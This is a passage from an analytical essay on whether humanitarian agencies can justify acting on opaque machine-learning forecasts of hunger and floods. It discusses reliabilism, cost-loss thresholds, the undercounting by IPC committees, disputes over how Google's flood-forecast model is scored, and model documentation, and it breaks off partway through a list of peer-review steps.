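Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend opaque medical systems by appealing to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't say how the process works. Most people trust their eyesight without knowing how it works. They apply this view to computers and call it computational reliabilism. In their view, a doctor is justified in believing that a dose of chemotherapy is right if the program that recommended it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

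They accept four kinds of evidence that a program is reliable, none of which requires anyone to follow its calculations. An agency could look for all four in a hunger model. Developers can check the program's results against known solutions and real observations, such as surveys held back from training. They can also vary its assumptions, for example to see whether the north still comes first if the grain price is 10% lower. Users can look at its record of success and failure elsewhere, and experts in the subject can judge whether to rely on it.

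In a closed district, however, nobody can make the observations needed to check a prediction, and the model may have no track record in similar places. The agency can then rely only on expert opinion and on tests that vary the model's assumptions. Those tests show only whether a prediction is stable, and a stable prediction about a siege can still be wrong.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations would give doctors better grounds for trust. If a second program outputs grain prices as the reason the model ranked the north first, the user has to trust that program, which may be as opaque as the model. This is a strong objection to post-hoc tools such as SHAP, but it doesn't apply to the three-term score, which people can read without a second program. Durán and Jongsma are also less opposed to transparency than they first appear. They present their theory as not requiring it, but later add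 it to their list of evidence and call it necessary, though insufficient.

Durán and Jongsma also deny that reliability is enough to justify action. They give the example of a program that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. After the same warning, one doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both doctors believe the program and want to keep the baby safe. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between justified belief and justified action. They find some of Durán and Jongsma's case compelling but still see reasons for fear.

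In the convoy case, too, the head of operations might have good grounds to believe that the north is closer to phase 4 but would still have to consider whether a militia will seize the food on the northern road and how many people the food would reach in each district. Computational reliabilism can therefore support the claim that the prediction is credible, but it does not show that the agency may act on it.

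### Decisions that need reasons

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues that the demand for explicability should apply to decisions rather than to AI systems, because whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the harm it could do, whoever or whatever makes it. Robbins's daughter owes an explanation when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts dancing. It would be odd to conclude from this that children in general must be explicable, and Robbins thinks it equally odd to say so of AI systems.

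This frees many opaque systems from the requirement. One of Robbins's examples is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It is 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and detects an arrest 30 seconds sooner on average. Robbins would judge it on accuracy alone, because a caller whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than if the program didn't exist. (That assumes the operators listen as carefully as they did before.)

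The same principle counts against letting the model's ranking decide where the convoy goes. Robbins holds that decisions that could harm people require an explanation, and that machine learning should not make any decision that requires one. Sending the only food north may leave people in the south to starve. Approval by the head of operations would not change much if the ranking were the only reason for the decision. An agency could more easily defend using the model to decide which district to telephone first, since its analysts would then look for their own evidence.

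Robbins also objects that an explanation from a machine learning system helps someone check a decision only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. In that case, Robbins argues, they could write those considerations into an ordinary program and do without machine learning. This does not follow for hunger prediction, because the agency and the elders might agree that prices, violence and rainfall are all acceptable considerations without knowing how much weight each deserves. A program can learn the weights from data and still produce a rule as readable as the three-term score.

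### When the odds favour acting

An agency can work out how likely a crisis must be before it acts by comparing what it would spend with what it stands to save. Suppose that an early shipment costs C. It prevents losses of L if a crisis comes, and achieves nothing otherwise. If the probability of a crisis is p, the shipment prevents losses of p × L on average, so it is worth sending when:

p × L > C, which is the same as p > C/L

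For a shipment that costs $2 million and would prevent $8 million in losses, the threshold is 2/8, or 0.25. If the model gives a probability of 0.40, the shipment should prevent 0.40 × $8 million = $3.2 million in losses on average, a net gain of $1.2 million.

This calculation depends heavily on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, but not on why the model gave 40%. The table shows what the agency gains on average by acting whenever the model gives 40%, depending on how often a crisis follows.

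| Actual frequency of crisis | Average gain from acting |
|---|---|
| 40% | $1.2 million |
| 30% | $0.4 million |
| 25% | Nothing |
| 15% | −$0.8 million |

If the true risk is 30%, the forecast is too high but the agency still does the right thing. If it is 15%, the agency loses money, on average, when it acts on the forecast. An agency that discovered this could correct the error without understanding it, by treating every 40% forecast as 15% and not sending the shipment.

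The rule supports the argument for unexplained predictions most strongly when losses are very large. If the same $2 million shipment could prevent $40 million of losses, the threshold would be 5%, and even a crude model may be enough to determine whether a district's risk is above that. But such a low threshold produces many false alarms. At a risk of exactly 5%, 19 out of 20 shipments go to places where no crisis comes, and an agency would have to persuade its donors that this was sensible.

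The same arithmetic shows when waiting is better. Suppose a survey could establish for certain whether a crisis was coming. The agency would then pay for the shipment only in the 40% of cases that needed it, and its average gain would be 0.40 × (8 − 2) = $2.4 million, twice the gain from acting at once. But if the survey took so long that the shipment could prevent only $5 million of losses, the average gain would drop to 0.40 × (5 − 2) = $1.2 million, the same as from acting on the prediction at once. Waiting would then be worse once the cost of the survey was included. Whether "waiting costs lives" therefore depends on quantities that the agency can at least estimate.

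To use the rule, somebody has to put a monetary value on deaths or leave them out. If the agency counts only lost animals and wages, a district of prosperous herders has more to lose than a district of destitute families. The rule then favours the herders, which is close to the opposite of impartiality.

The rule also treats each shipment as a separate decision, but agencies have fixed budgets. Suppose the north has a 0.40 probability of crisis and $8 million to lose, while the south has a 0.30 probability and $12 million to lose. Both probabilities are above their thresholds, so the rule supports helping both regions. If the agency has only one convoy, it can prevent an average of $3.2 million of losses in the north or $3.6 million in the south. The cost of helping the north is therefore the $3.6 million the convoy would have saved on average in the south. Using that cost as C raises the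 north's threshold to 3.6/8, or 0.45, which is above its 0.40 probability of crisis.

Calibration can't determine whether the agency should prevent the largest total loss or help the people in the worst condition first. That is a choice about values, and the agency can explain it to the southern elders even if it can't explain the probabilities.

### Whether expert judgement is less opaque

Defenders of opaque models often point out that people are also bad at explaining their decisions. The comparison is fair in hunger analysis, because the usual alternative to a model is a committee. IPC analysts meet behind closed doors, and people who use their ratings have called the process a "black box".

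Lentz, Michelson and colleagues (2025) tested the committees' work in *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*. They interviewed more than 20 humanitarian decision-makers and analysts, many of whom suspected that the committees inflated the number of hungry people to attract money. They then examined nearly 10,000 ratings of areas in 33 countries, made between 2017 and 2023.

For 1,849 of these ratings, in 15 countries, the researchers also had results from the household surveys that the committees had used. A survey usually yields several measures of hunger, such as how varied people's diets are, how often they go without food and whether they are selling their belongings. Each measure implies that a certain share of people are in phase 3 or worse. The average of these shares implied a total of 293.1 million people, while the committees had counted 226.9 million. By that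 standard, the committees missed 66.2 million people, or more than one in five. Using the worst measure in each place instead of the average gave a total of 488.2 million.

The ratings also bunched just below the 20% cutoff for phase 3. The researchers grouped the ratings in steps of five percentage points and fitted a smooth curve to estimate how many should fall at each step. They found 46% more than expected at 15%, the last step before the cutoff, and 15% and 19% fewer than expected at 25% and 30%. This bunching explains little of the shortfall, since only about 6.5% of the missing people were in areas near the cutoff.

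The committees undercounted most when the measures disagreed. Kathy Baylis, one of the researchers, suggests in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity* that the committees fear being accused of exaggeration, so "when in doubt, they undercount". If she is right, widespread suspicion that the figures are inflated may have helped to lower them.

However, the average of several survey measures is only an estimate of hunger. A committee may have known that one of the measures was misleading in its area, although the result held up when the researchers left out any single measure. The committee may also have lowered its figure because food aid was on the way. The researchers could check this only in Afghanistan, and could not rule it out. They found no undercounting of people in phase 4 or worse, the group that matters most for the convoy.

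*Inside the black box*, a working paper on how consistently committees made the same 1,849 ratings, finds that only 3% fell outside the range that the IPC's manual allows for the survey results. But that range is very wide. Where committees put 30% of people in phase 3 or worse, the different measures implied anything from 20% to 67% on average. Less than half the time, committees chose the phase that most of their measures indicated. They also gave the measures different weights in different countries, and sometimes in the same country from one round to the next. The data can't show whether these differences reflect local knowledge or the influence of the most forceful committee members.

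Experts' forecasts raise further doubts. *New Paper* (2026), from HeiGIT, a mapping institute in Heidelberg, describes a comparison of IPC and FEWS NET ratings for Somalia from 2017 to 2025. The two systems agreed closely about current conditions but less closely about the future, and FEWS NET projected emergency and famine more often. The IPC's projections matched its own later assessments 64.5% of the time, and FEWS NET's matched its own 61.8% of the time. Both systems tended to project too little hunger at the low end of the scale and too much at the high end. The overestimates make them less likely to miss a disaster but more likely to trigger aid too early.

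Those percentages may understate the forecasters' skill. If a warning brings food that prevents the crisis, the projection will look wrong because the crisis it projected did not happen. Even so, switching from one system to the other would change when an agency releases money.

Anyone who rejects a model because its reasoning is hidden should therefore be uneasy about a committee too. But committee members have reasons, even if they don't publish them, and a donor or a district official can ask for them. *Inside the black box* notes that an organisation can register its disagreement with a rating, and that members in a minority can request an outside review. The committees could become much less opaque by recording why they trusted one measure over another, but a procedural change like this can't reveal why a neural network made a prediction.

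Flaws in expert ratings also weaken the case for models trained on them, such as those in the 80-country study. A model that matched the IPC committees perfectly would get a perfect test score, even though it would put too many areas at 15%, as the committees do. Each fault critics find in the committees therefore makes agreement with their ratings weaker evidence of accuracy. A developer who says "our model is accurate and the experts are unreliable" needs other evidence, such as later measurements of malnutrition.

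### Who bears the errors

Even a model that makes fewer mistakes than a committee may be unacceptable if its mistakes fall on people whom aid workers have a duty to protect. A public health service might adopt a skin cancer program trained mostly on light skin, on the grounds that it helps many patients now and developers can improve it later. This reasoning is much harder for aid workers to accept. They owe humanity and impartiality to each person, so they cannot treat the program's mistakes on patients with dark skin as a fault to correct in the next version.

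Defenders of opaque models can reply that scarcity forces an agency to leave some people without help whatever method it uses. A family that starves because of a committee's mistake is treated with no more dignity than one that starves because of a model's. It would therefore be wrong to reject the more accurate method only because its predictions cannot be explained.

The objection is stronger when the errors repeatedly affect the same people. Suppose a model rates 80 farming districts and 20 herding districts, and gets 90 of the 100 right. It could be right about 78 of the farming districts (97.5%) but only 12 of the herding districts (60%). An agency that relied on the model would repeatedly fail the herders while reporting 90% accuracy, and would breach the principle of impartiality without intending to discriminate.

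Buijsman describes a reply from the philosopher Krishnan, who argues that developers can find and correct discrimination without explanations. They can compare a model's results for different groups, as in the example, and adjust the model. This works well where somebody records the outcomes and the groups, but nobody does so in a closed district. There, an analyst who could see that the model relied on grain prices might guess, before any herders went hungry, that it would do badly for them because they depend more on the price of animals.

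A further objection is that the argument assumes benefits that nobody has proved. A hunger model's test score measures how well its predictions match past ratings, not whether acting on them got food to people in time. Defenders of opaque systems sometimes compare them to aeroplanes, which people were happy to board while scientists still argued about what keeps them up, but those passengers already had evidence that aeroplanes could fly.

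Accurate advice doesn't always improve decisions, either. Buijsman cites an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with help from a system that was 86% accurate, largely because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another experiment, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who saw bare answers relied on it more, even after its answers got worse.

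These experiments involved ordinary tasks rather than famine, and the evidence for explanations is mixed. Buijsman acknowledges that the usual tools for explaining opaque models have improved people's decisions little or not at all, perhaps because they explain so little. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results, nobody can object to it on those grounds. The people who want to use one for the convoy would have to show that it leads to better results.

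### Whether a simpler model would do

Under this argument, the agency must choose between an accurate model and one that people can understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects that choice, arguing that an interpretable model often predicts just as well. Durán and Jongsma report Rudin's conclusion that black boxes have no place in sensitive fields such as medicine, and reply that insisting on interpretable models might defeat the purpose of using AI. They assume that interpretable models predict less well, which is the point in dispute. Buijsman cites four studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

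Recent results on food crises are less favourable to Rudin. In the 80-country study, the complex models consistently did better than the simple ones. But the simple models were among the simplest available, so the study doesn't show how well a more carefully designed interpretable model would do. One readable rule, predicting no change in any district, was right almost as often as the best model. However, it was worse at ranking districts by risk, which the convoy decision requires.

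An agency can find out what it would lose by requiring an explanation if it runs a readable model alongside the opaque one. If both models rank the north first, the head of operations can give the southern elders the reasons from the readable model, provided the agency is relying on that model and would have changed its plan had that model ranked the south first. If the rankings differ, analysts know which two districts to investigate before the trucks leave.

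## Testing a prediction when outcomes go unseen

Running a readable model beside an opaque one shows where their predictions differ, but finding out which was right requires an observed outcome, and in a closed district the outcome may never be observed. This problem is easier to study with floods, because many rivers have gauges that record their flow every day, and researchers can withhold those records from a model and then test it against them. But most rivers have no gauge, so people who use a flood model there must rely on tests made elsewhere, as an agency does with a hunger model in a besieged town.

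### Google's flood forecasts

Google publishes river forecasts on a free website, Flood Hub, for areas where 2 billion people live in more than 150 countries. Aid organisations in Nigeria already act on them. Matias (2026) reports in *How governments and organizations are leveraging Google’s AI breakthroughs for crisis resilience* that the UN's humanitarian coordination office has a programme in Adamawa State that starts early measures, such as preparing shelters, when the forecasts show a high risk of serious flooding. In Kogi State, the charity GiveDirectly used the forecasts to send families cash before the floods, so that they could leave safely or buy sandbags. Matias, a Google vice-president, doesn't report how often the forecasts were right.

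The first global model behind Flood Hub was a neural network that processed the past year of daily weather for the land draining into a river, then estimated the river's flow for the current day and the next seven. It carried information from one day to the next in a memory of 256 numbers. None of these numbers had a label such as "wet soil", so the model was opaque even to people who had the code. It did not use measured flow as an input, so Google could run it on any river.

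*Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) claims that, for rivers without gauges, its AI model's forecasts up to five days ahead were about as reliable as the same-day estimates of GloFAS, the European Union's global flood system, or more reliable. It also claims that the model predicted 5-year floods at least as accurately as GloFAS predicted 1-year floods.

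A 5-year flood is a flow that a river has a one in five chance of exceeding in any given year. It can happen two years running. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) cautions that a rare flow does not necessarily flood anyone's home.

To simulate rivers without gauges, the researchers divided 5,680 gauges at random into ten groups, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. They held out years in a similar way. Their earlier preprint, *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (2023), reports that the model scored higher than GloFAS at 60% of gauges for 5-year floods and at 49% for 10-year floods. The comparison gave GloFAS an advantage, because its developers had already tuned it on some of the rivers and years in the test.

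### What counts as a hit

These scores combine precision and recall. If TP is the number of correct warnings, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed floods, then:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A model with 90% precision and 10% recall has an ordinary average of 50% but an F1 of only 18%. None of the formulas counts days when the model correctly predicted no flood. A 10-year flood comes about once in 3,650 days, so if those days counted, a model that never warned anyone would look almost perfect.

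Before using the formulas, someone has to decide which warnings were correct. Nearing and colleagues calculated two thresholds for each river, one from its measured flow and one from the model's simulated flow for past years. They counted a hit if the measured and simulated flows each crossed their own threshold within two days of each other.

Suppose a river's 10-year level is 1,000 cubic metres per second. The model underestimates flow, so its 10-year level is 800. The river peaks at 1,050 on 3 May, and the simulated river peaks at 850 on 5 May. Under Nearing and colleagues' rule, this is a hit. If the model had to reach the river's threshold of 1,000, it would be a miss. If the river and the model kept their own thresholds but the dates had to match, the flood would count as both a miss on 3 May and a false alarm on 5 May.

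### The stricter count

Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, rescored the model's published predictions for the same 5,065 gauged basins using stricter rules. They required the flood and the prediction to fall on the same day, and they took both thresholds from measured flow.

The timing rule alone caused much of the drop in scores. With the model's own thresholds kept, it lowered the median F1 for 5-year floods from about 0.42 to under 0.20. Taking the thresholds from measured flow while keeping the two-day allowance also lowered the scores for every size of flood except 1-year floods.

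Large floods are so rare that most gauges have recorded too few to be scored individually, and only about 260 of the basins had a 100-year flood on record. Li and colleagues therefore pooled the floods from all basins. In this table, the original rule uses the model's own thresholds and allows a timing error of up to two days, while the strict rule uses measured thresholds and allows no timing error. The recall figures under the strict rule are upper limits.

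| Size of flood | Precision, original rule | Recall, original rule | Precision, strict rule | Recall, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 32% | 34% | 7% | 6% |
| 50-year | 21% | 21% | 2% | 5% |
| 100-year | 17% | 14% | 1% | 6% |

For 10-year floods under the strict rule, F1 = 2 × 0.07 × 0.06 / (0.07 + 0.06) = 0.0084 / 0.13, or about 0.065. If an agency released money every time such a model showed a 10-year flood, 7 of 100 activations would be right and 93 wrong. Those 7 floods would be 6% of about 117, so 110 floods would come without a payment. Under the original rule, 32 of the 100 activations would be right, and about 62 floods would come without a payment.

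This difference could decide whether the agency should use the model. Under the cost-loss rule, a payment that costs a quarter of the losses it prevents is worth making if at least one warning in four is right. The model would meet that threshold at 32% but not at 7%, even though its predictions are the same in both cases.

These figures are all for nowcasts, which are made largely from weather that has already happened. An aid programme has to act days earlier, on forecast rain, and Li and colleagues expect the model to do worse with that lead time. The figures are also worldwide totals for a model that Google has since replaced. They don't measure the forecasts for Adamawa or Kogi, where an agency could choose the rivers it covers and set its trigger at a smaller flood.

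The strict rule is too harsh in some ways. It counts a warning as false if the flood came a day later, or if the river stopped just short of its 10-year level, yet a family that had moved its animals to high ground might be grateful for either warning. The dates are also imprecise, because weather data follow universal time while gauges follow local time, so one storm can fall on different dates in the two records.

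But a two-day window is too generous for a nowcast, because it counts a flood as detected even if the model flags it two days after it arrived. An agency could choose a window that suits its plan, perhaps accepting warnings up to two days early but none that come late.

Li and colleagues found that more than 90% of warnings were false and more than 90% of extreme floods were missed, but those figures depend on the strict rule. Their results under the rule that Google's researchers chose are harder to dismiss. About two-thirds of the warnings of 10-year floods were still false, and about two-thirds of the floods were missed. Li and colleagues found that the model was better than GloFAS with either kind of threshold, but it is hard to call it reliable for 10-year floods.

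### Why forecasters use simulated thresholds

There are good reasons to take thresholds from simulated flow. On a river without a gauge, nobody knows the real 10-year level, so the threshold can only come from the model's own history. Simulated thresholds also cancel out a steady bias. If a model puts every flow 20% too low, its 10-year level will also be 20% too low, and the alarm will still sound on the right days. If the real 10-year level were 1,000 and an agency used that as the threshold for the same model, the alarm would not sound until the river reached 1,250.

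Working flood services issue warnings this way. GloFAS publishes a set of thresholds for each square of its map, fitted to its own simulated flows. *Hapi* (2026), which presents another model, adopts these thresholds so that its definition of a flood matches the one GloFAS uses for warnings.

Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026), in *AIFL*, scored a flood model from the European weather centre ECMWF with the model's own thresholds and with measured ones, requiring same-day timing for both. For 5-year floods, the model's own thresholds gave a precision of 86% and a recall of 14%, while measured thresholds gave 37% and 35%. These figures imply an F1 of about 0.25 with the model's own thresholds and 0.36 with measured ones, so using a model's own thresholds doesn't always raise its score. For 10-year floods, the model's own thresholds gave a precision of 100% and a recall of zero, which means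 the model had no false alarms only because it predicted no floods.

Taccari and colleagues concede that the high precision is partly an artefact of the method, but still consider simulated thresholds the right ones for judging a warning service. Two of the ten researchers also worked on the Google study, so the group is not entirely outside the dispute.

In their example from Belgium, Storm Henk brought a small river to a peak of about 57 cubic metres per second in January 2024, roughly a 5-year flood by its gauge. The model's thresholds for this river were unusually low, so the same flow counted as a 20-year flood or worse. Several forecasts were higher still. Zambia's plan for early flood aid uses a 20-year threshold, and a similar plan tied to this model would have paid out for a flood four times as common as intended.

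Simulated thresholds are suitable for testing whether an alarm sounds at the right time, and measured ones for testing whether the model gets the size of the flood right. An agency that makes one fixed payment mainly needs the alarm, while one that must decide which villages to evacuate also needs the size. Li and colleagues accept simulated thresholds for some purposes but argue that anyone who claims a model is ready for real warnings should also test it against measured ones. They are right, at least for rivers with gauges. Simulated thresholds cancel out the model's bias only if that bias is as large in a flood as in ordinary weather, and nobody can check that on an ungauged river.

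### Hiding whole regions

An agency that can't observe outcomes in a district has to rely on evidence from other places. Researchers can test a flood model on gauges they hid from it during training, but hiding gauges at random makes the test fairly easy, because the model may have trained on another gauge a few miles up the same river. Nearing and colleagues therefore also hid every gauge in a continent, in a climate zone or in a set of connected rivers. With whole climate zones hidden, the model did only about as well as GloFAS on some measures. Local data still matter to the second version of the model, which now runs Flood Hub. In *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026) found that its median score fell by 0.12, from 0.83, on rivers whose gauges they had left out of training.

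Developers could test a hunger model in the same way. They would delete every row for South Sudan, train the model on the other countries and then predict hunger in South Sudan. This is harder than the test in the 80-country study, which split the data by date and trained the model on each district's past. A good result would be evidence that the model works in a country it wasn't trained on, but the test can't include a siege that nobody surveyed.

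If an agency could predict where the flood model would perform badly, it could leave those rivers out of a scheme. Nearing and colleagues trained a second program to predict, from features such as a basin's size and dryness, whether the model would score above or below average there. It was right about 73% of the time. Dry basins were difficult because their rivers are nearly empty for months and then rise suddenly. The program was much worse at predicting whether Google's flood model or GloFAS would do better on a given river, and it usually chose Google's even where GloFAS had the higher score.

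### Replaying past crises

An agency can also run a model on past years to see when it would have raised the alarm, but testing it only on past disasters hides false alarms. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026), in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, imagine a group that advertises a model because it predicted the start of each of the last three great floods to within a day. An agency pays for a large response to the next warning, and no flood comes. The model had predicted ten floods in the period when three happened, so its recall was 100% but its precision, which nobody had asked about, was 30%. A fair test also has to cover the weeks without disasters, running the model at the same intervals at which the agency would receive forecasts.

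A replay must also use only the information available at the time. Weather services later correct their records, and a model that does well with corrected weather may do badly with forecasts. When Taccari and colleagues trained their model on corrected weather alone and then gave it real forecasts, its average score across about 2,000 rivers was 0.21, where 1 is perfect. Further training on old forecasts raised the average to 0.44, mostly by improving scores on the rivers where it had done worst. In the Belgian flood, the forecast issued on 27 December missed the coming peak because the weather forecast underestimated the rain, a failure that a replay with corrected rainfall would have hidden.

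The years in the replay must be new to the model. Duku (2025), in *Enhancing flood forecasting reliability in data-scarce regions*, reported that Bakaano-Hydro detected floods better than both Google's model and GloFAS at 470 gauges. An anonymous referee objected that Duku had counted the model's successes in the period used to train it. Less obviously, test years also become part of the training if developers try twenty versions and keep the one that does best on those years. Aitken and colleagues add that AI weather models have often trained on nearly all the weather on record, so a separate set of rain gauges is not an independent check if it covers the same years.

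Even a well-run test on past disasters covers few of them. A country might have had two famines in 20 years, one after a drought and one in a war with different front lines. A model that would have predicted both has passed only two tests, and neither involved a siege like the present one.

### Comparison with a simple guess

Any score means little until someone works out what a person with no model could have achieved. Hydrologists have a measure with such a guess built in, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

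NSE = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the river's average flow)

A perfect model scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. The European model had a median score of 0.53 when the weather was forecast one day ahead, but the median fell below zero when it was forecast more than five days ahead. At that range, an agency would have done better on a typical river to assume average flow.

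For hunger, the natural baseline is to predict no change, which was right almost as often as the best model in the 80-country study. A model should also be compared with the best available forecast, not only a crude one. Aitken and colleagues describe an invented official who pays millions for a rainfall model because it is 30% better than the seasonal average, when free models would have been 45% better. Li and colleagues similarly object to using GloFAS as the comparison for Google's flood model, because many countries have local models that do better than any global one. Owen's *Keeping Humans in the Loop Improves Flood Forecasting* supports them, reporting that in a recent American test a regional forecast centre's own system generally predicted flow and peaks better than machine-learning models did, except at very short range.

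That centre has gauges and experienced staff. GloFAS may be a fair benchmark for rivers that have neither. But a model that outperforms every available alternative can still be wrong too often to act on.

### Calibration tables

A calibration table, which compares predicted probabilities with outcomes, needs many cases. If a perfectly calibrated model gives each of 20 districts a 30% chance of crisis, six crises should follow on average, but anything from two to ten would be unremarkable. A table that small can't distinguish a true risk of 15% from one of 40%. With 500 districts, the share that have a crisis would normally fall between 26% and 34%.

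A more serious weakness is that a model can be calibrated overall and badly wrong about the places that matter. Suppose a model gives 100 districts a 30% risk:

| Districts | Number given 30% | Crises that followed | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| Closed | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The agency never sees the second or third row. It would conclude from the open districts that the model's probabilities are slightly too high, and it might lower them all to 25%. That would move the figure for the closed districts even further from their true risk of 50%.

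### Checking later

Some outcomes become visible after the decision. Satellites can photograph a flooded valley that no one can reach, and radar works through cloud. After floods in Colombia in February 2026, according to Matias, the UN's satellite centre compared radar images of the water with AI-made maps of buildings to find damaged infrastructure. An agency could use such images to check whether a warning was right, but they would not show whether the river had passed its 10-year level, and a short flood may fall between satellite passes. If a model produced the building map, the check also depends on a second prediction.

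Satellites can't detect hunger, so the agency can check a prediction directly only if a district reopens and surveyors go in. By then the hungriest families may have died or left. Surveyors who weigh the children still there could find a moderate problem and conclude that the warning was exaggerated. Interviews with people who fled can fill part of this gap, although those who had the money or strength to leave may have been better off than those who stayed. The districts that reopen first are also likely to have had the lightest fighting.

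These checks are worth little unless the agency can prove what the model predicted. Aitken and colleagues recommend archiving forecasts or lodging them with a third party when they are issued. They also want developers who change the definition of an event after seeing results to report the scores under both definitions. An agency with a closed district could, with little extra work, file its ranking on the day it is made, along with the measure of hunger that will count as the outcome, and check the ranking once the road opens.

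### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Even a complete record of outcomes can be misleading, because aid sent in response to a correct warning may prevent the emergency that would have confirmed it. Suppose a model predicts that 100 districts will reach phase 4, and an agency sends food to all of them. Without the food, 60 would have reached phase 4. The food keeps 40 of those 60 in phase 3, so the records show 20 emergencies among the 100 districts. Another 20 districts that had no warning, and therefore no food, also reach phase 4.

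| Measure | If no food had been sent | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60 / 100 = 60% | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| Recall | 60 / 80 = 75% | 20 / 40 = 50% |

The more emergencies the food prevents, the lower the model's recorded precision. If the food had prevented all 60 emergencies, the recorded precision would have been zero. The emergencies the model missed still appear in the record, because nobody helped those districts.

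Flood models mostly avoid this problem. Sandbags and cash protect families without lowering the river, so the gauge still shows whether the forecast was right, except when a dam operator releases water early because of a warning. Being able to check forecasts this way is one reason researchers have so much data for arguing about Google's model, and why a hunger model with the same record of success would be harder to defend. An agency can get part of this advantage by also scoring the predictions that food aid doesn't affect, such as next month's rainfall. But a model that predicts rainfall correctly may still be wrong about who will go hungry.

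The same reasoning can excuse a useless model. If every false alarm might have been a disaster averted, no result could count against the model. The agency can often use the details of the response to check whether aid prevented the emergency. If the trucks arrived a month after the predicted date, or carried food for only 5% of the people, the aid can't be why the emergency never came, and the agency should count the warning as false.

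A fixed trigger offers a better test. If the agency sends food wherever the predicted risk is 40% or more, districts at 39% and 41% are almost equally at risk, but only those at 41% get food. Suppose that 38% of the districts just below the trigger reach phase 4, and 15% of those just above it do. This would suggest that the model's probabilities were about right and that the food probably accounts for most of the difference. The test requires dozens of districts near the trigger and people to measure hunger on both sides of it, so it suits a large programme in a country where monitors can travel freely. It also provides little evidence about districts far above the trigger.

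A single convoy allows no such comparison. If the north gets the food and stays in phase 3, either the food worked or the model was wrong about the danger, and a survey of the north alone may not show which. The south received nothing from the convoy, so its condition is easier to interpret. If surveyors can enter only one district when the roads reopen, they will learn more about the model in the south.

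## What can be known about a system's design and reasons

An agency may never find out whether its ranking was right, but it can learn a good deal about the model that produced it. The developers can tell it what they trained the model to predict, whose data they used and who chose the score that triggers an alarm. Because people made those choices, the developers can explain them in a few pages, even for a neural network with a million parameters. But explaining why the north got a particular score takes a second calculation, and the result is easy to misread.

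### Choices that developers can disclose

A model's target is the quantity it learns to predict. For most of the 80-country study, the target was whether a district would be in phase 3 or worse, so phase 3 and famine counted as the same outcome. Suppose such a model gives the north a 95% probability of crisis and the south 90%. The north is then more likely to be in phase 3 or worse, but the south could be closer to famine. The head of operations might conclude from the probabilities that the north is hungrier, a mistake that one sentence of documentation stating the target would prevent.

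What a model predicts also limits how it can be used. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Reviewing the Danish Refugee Council's Foresight Model* describes a machine-learning model, built with IBM, that predicts total forced displacement from a country one to three years ahead. An aid organisation could use that forecast to plan a budget, but not to work out which border crossing will need tents next week.

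The training data determine which people a model can learn about. Haas, a data protection researcher at Maastricht University, argued in 2025 that a model can learn to associate urgency with visibility. Satellite images, phone records and location-tagged posts may cluster in places that journalists cover or donors already fund. Suppose two districts are equally hungry. One has a donor-funded clinic that reported 60 malnourished children last month, while the other has no clinic and reported none. A model that learns from clinic reports will favour the first district. If the developers then test it only in districts with clinics, it will score well and nobody will notice the problem. Haas therefore considers choosing the test data as important as choosing the training data.

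Developers can seldom measure need directly, so they use a proxy. A drought plan in Niger releases money from a UN emergency fund when forecasts or measurements show too little rain. Rainfall is a reasonable proxy for the needs of farmers who depend on it, but heat can ruin a crop in a year of normal rain, and the plan would then release nothing. A proxy for need can also reveal information that an agency should not use. Distance from the capital may be a fair measure of how hard it is to deliver food, but if an ethnic minority lives in the remotest hills, distance is also a strong indicator of ethnicity. Haas recommends checking the training data for such proxies.

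Somebody also has to choose the cutoff. *Drought Anticipatory Action Trigger in Burkina Faso* (2022), from the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA), describes a trigger that depends on how likely poor rains are and how large an area the forecast covers. Suppose such a rule required a 50% chance of poor rains over at least a fifth of the region. Herders in a dry pocket covering 15% of the region would get nothing, even if their chance of poor rains was 80%. That rule is not opaque, and the herders could contest it if they knew that it existed and who had written it.

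Disclosure can also reveal weaknesses in a model's inputs. Machefer and colleagues published the code and data for the 80-country study, along with a description of each input. The description shows that the local food prices are estimates from another machine-learning model. The displacement figures are national, so they can't help the model distinguish between districts in the same country. The researchers also acknowledge that filling gaps with later economic figures gave the model information a forecaster would not have had, though they expect this made little difference. An agency could learn all of this without tracing any predictions through the model's decision trees.

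### Documentation and peer review

In 2018, a group of data scientists, aid workers and ethicists set up a simple scheme for data scientists to review the code of each other's models. The group's members soon decided they also needed to cover ethical and practical questions, according to the Humanitarian Data Science and Ethics Group's *A Framework for the Ethical Use of Advanced Data Science Methods* (2020). The UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data took over the work and published a draft framework in 2019. Its *How can my organization ensure responsible data practice* explains that it did so partly because the sector had no common standard for documenting models or judging whether they were ready to use.

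The Centre simplified the process after trying it on real models, because the technical paperwork had threatened to crowd out issues that mattered to decision-makers. Centre for Humanitarian Data's *An Updated Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics* introduced standard templates for a process with five steps:

1. The developers fill in a Model Card, which covers the model's intended use, how they built and tested it, and whether it is ready for use.
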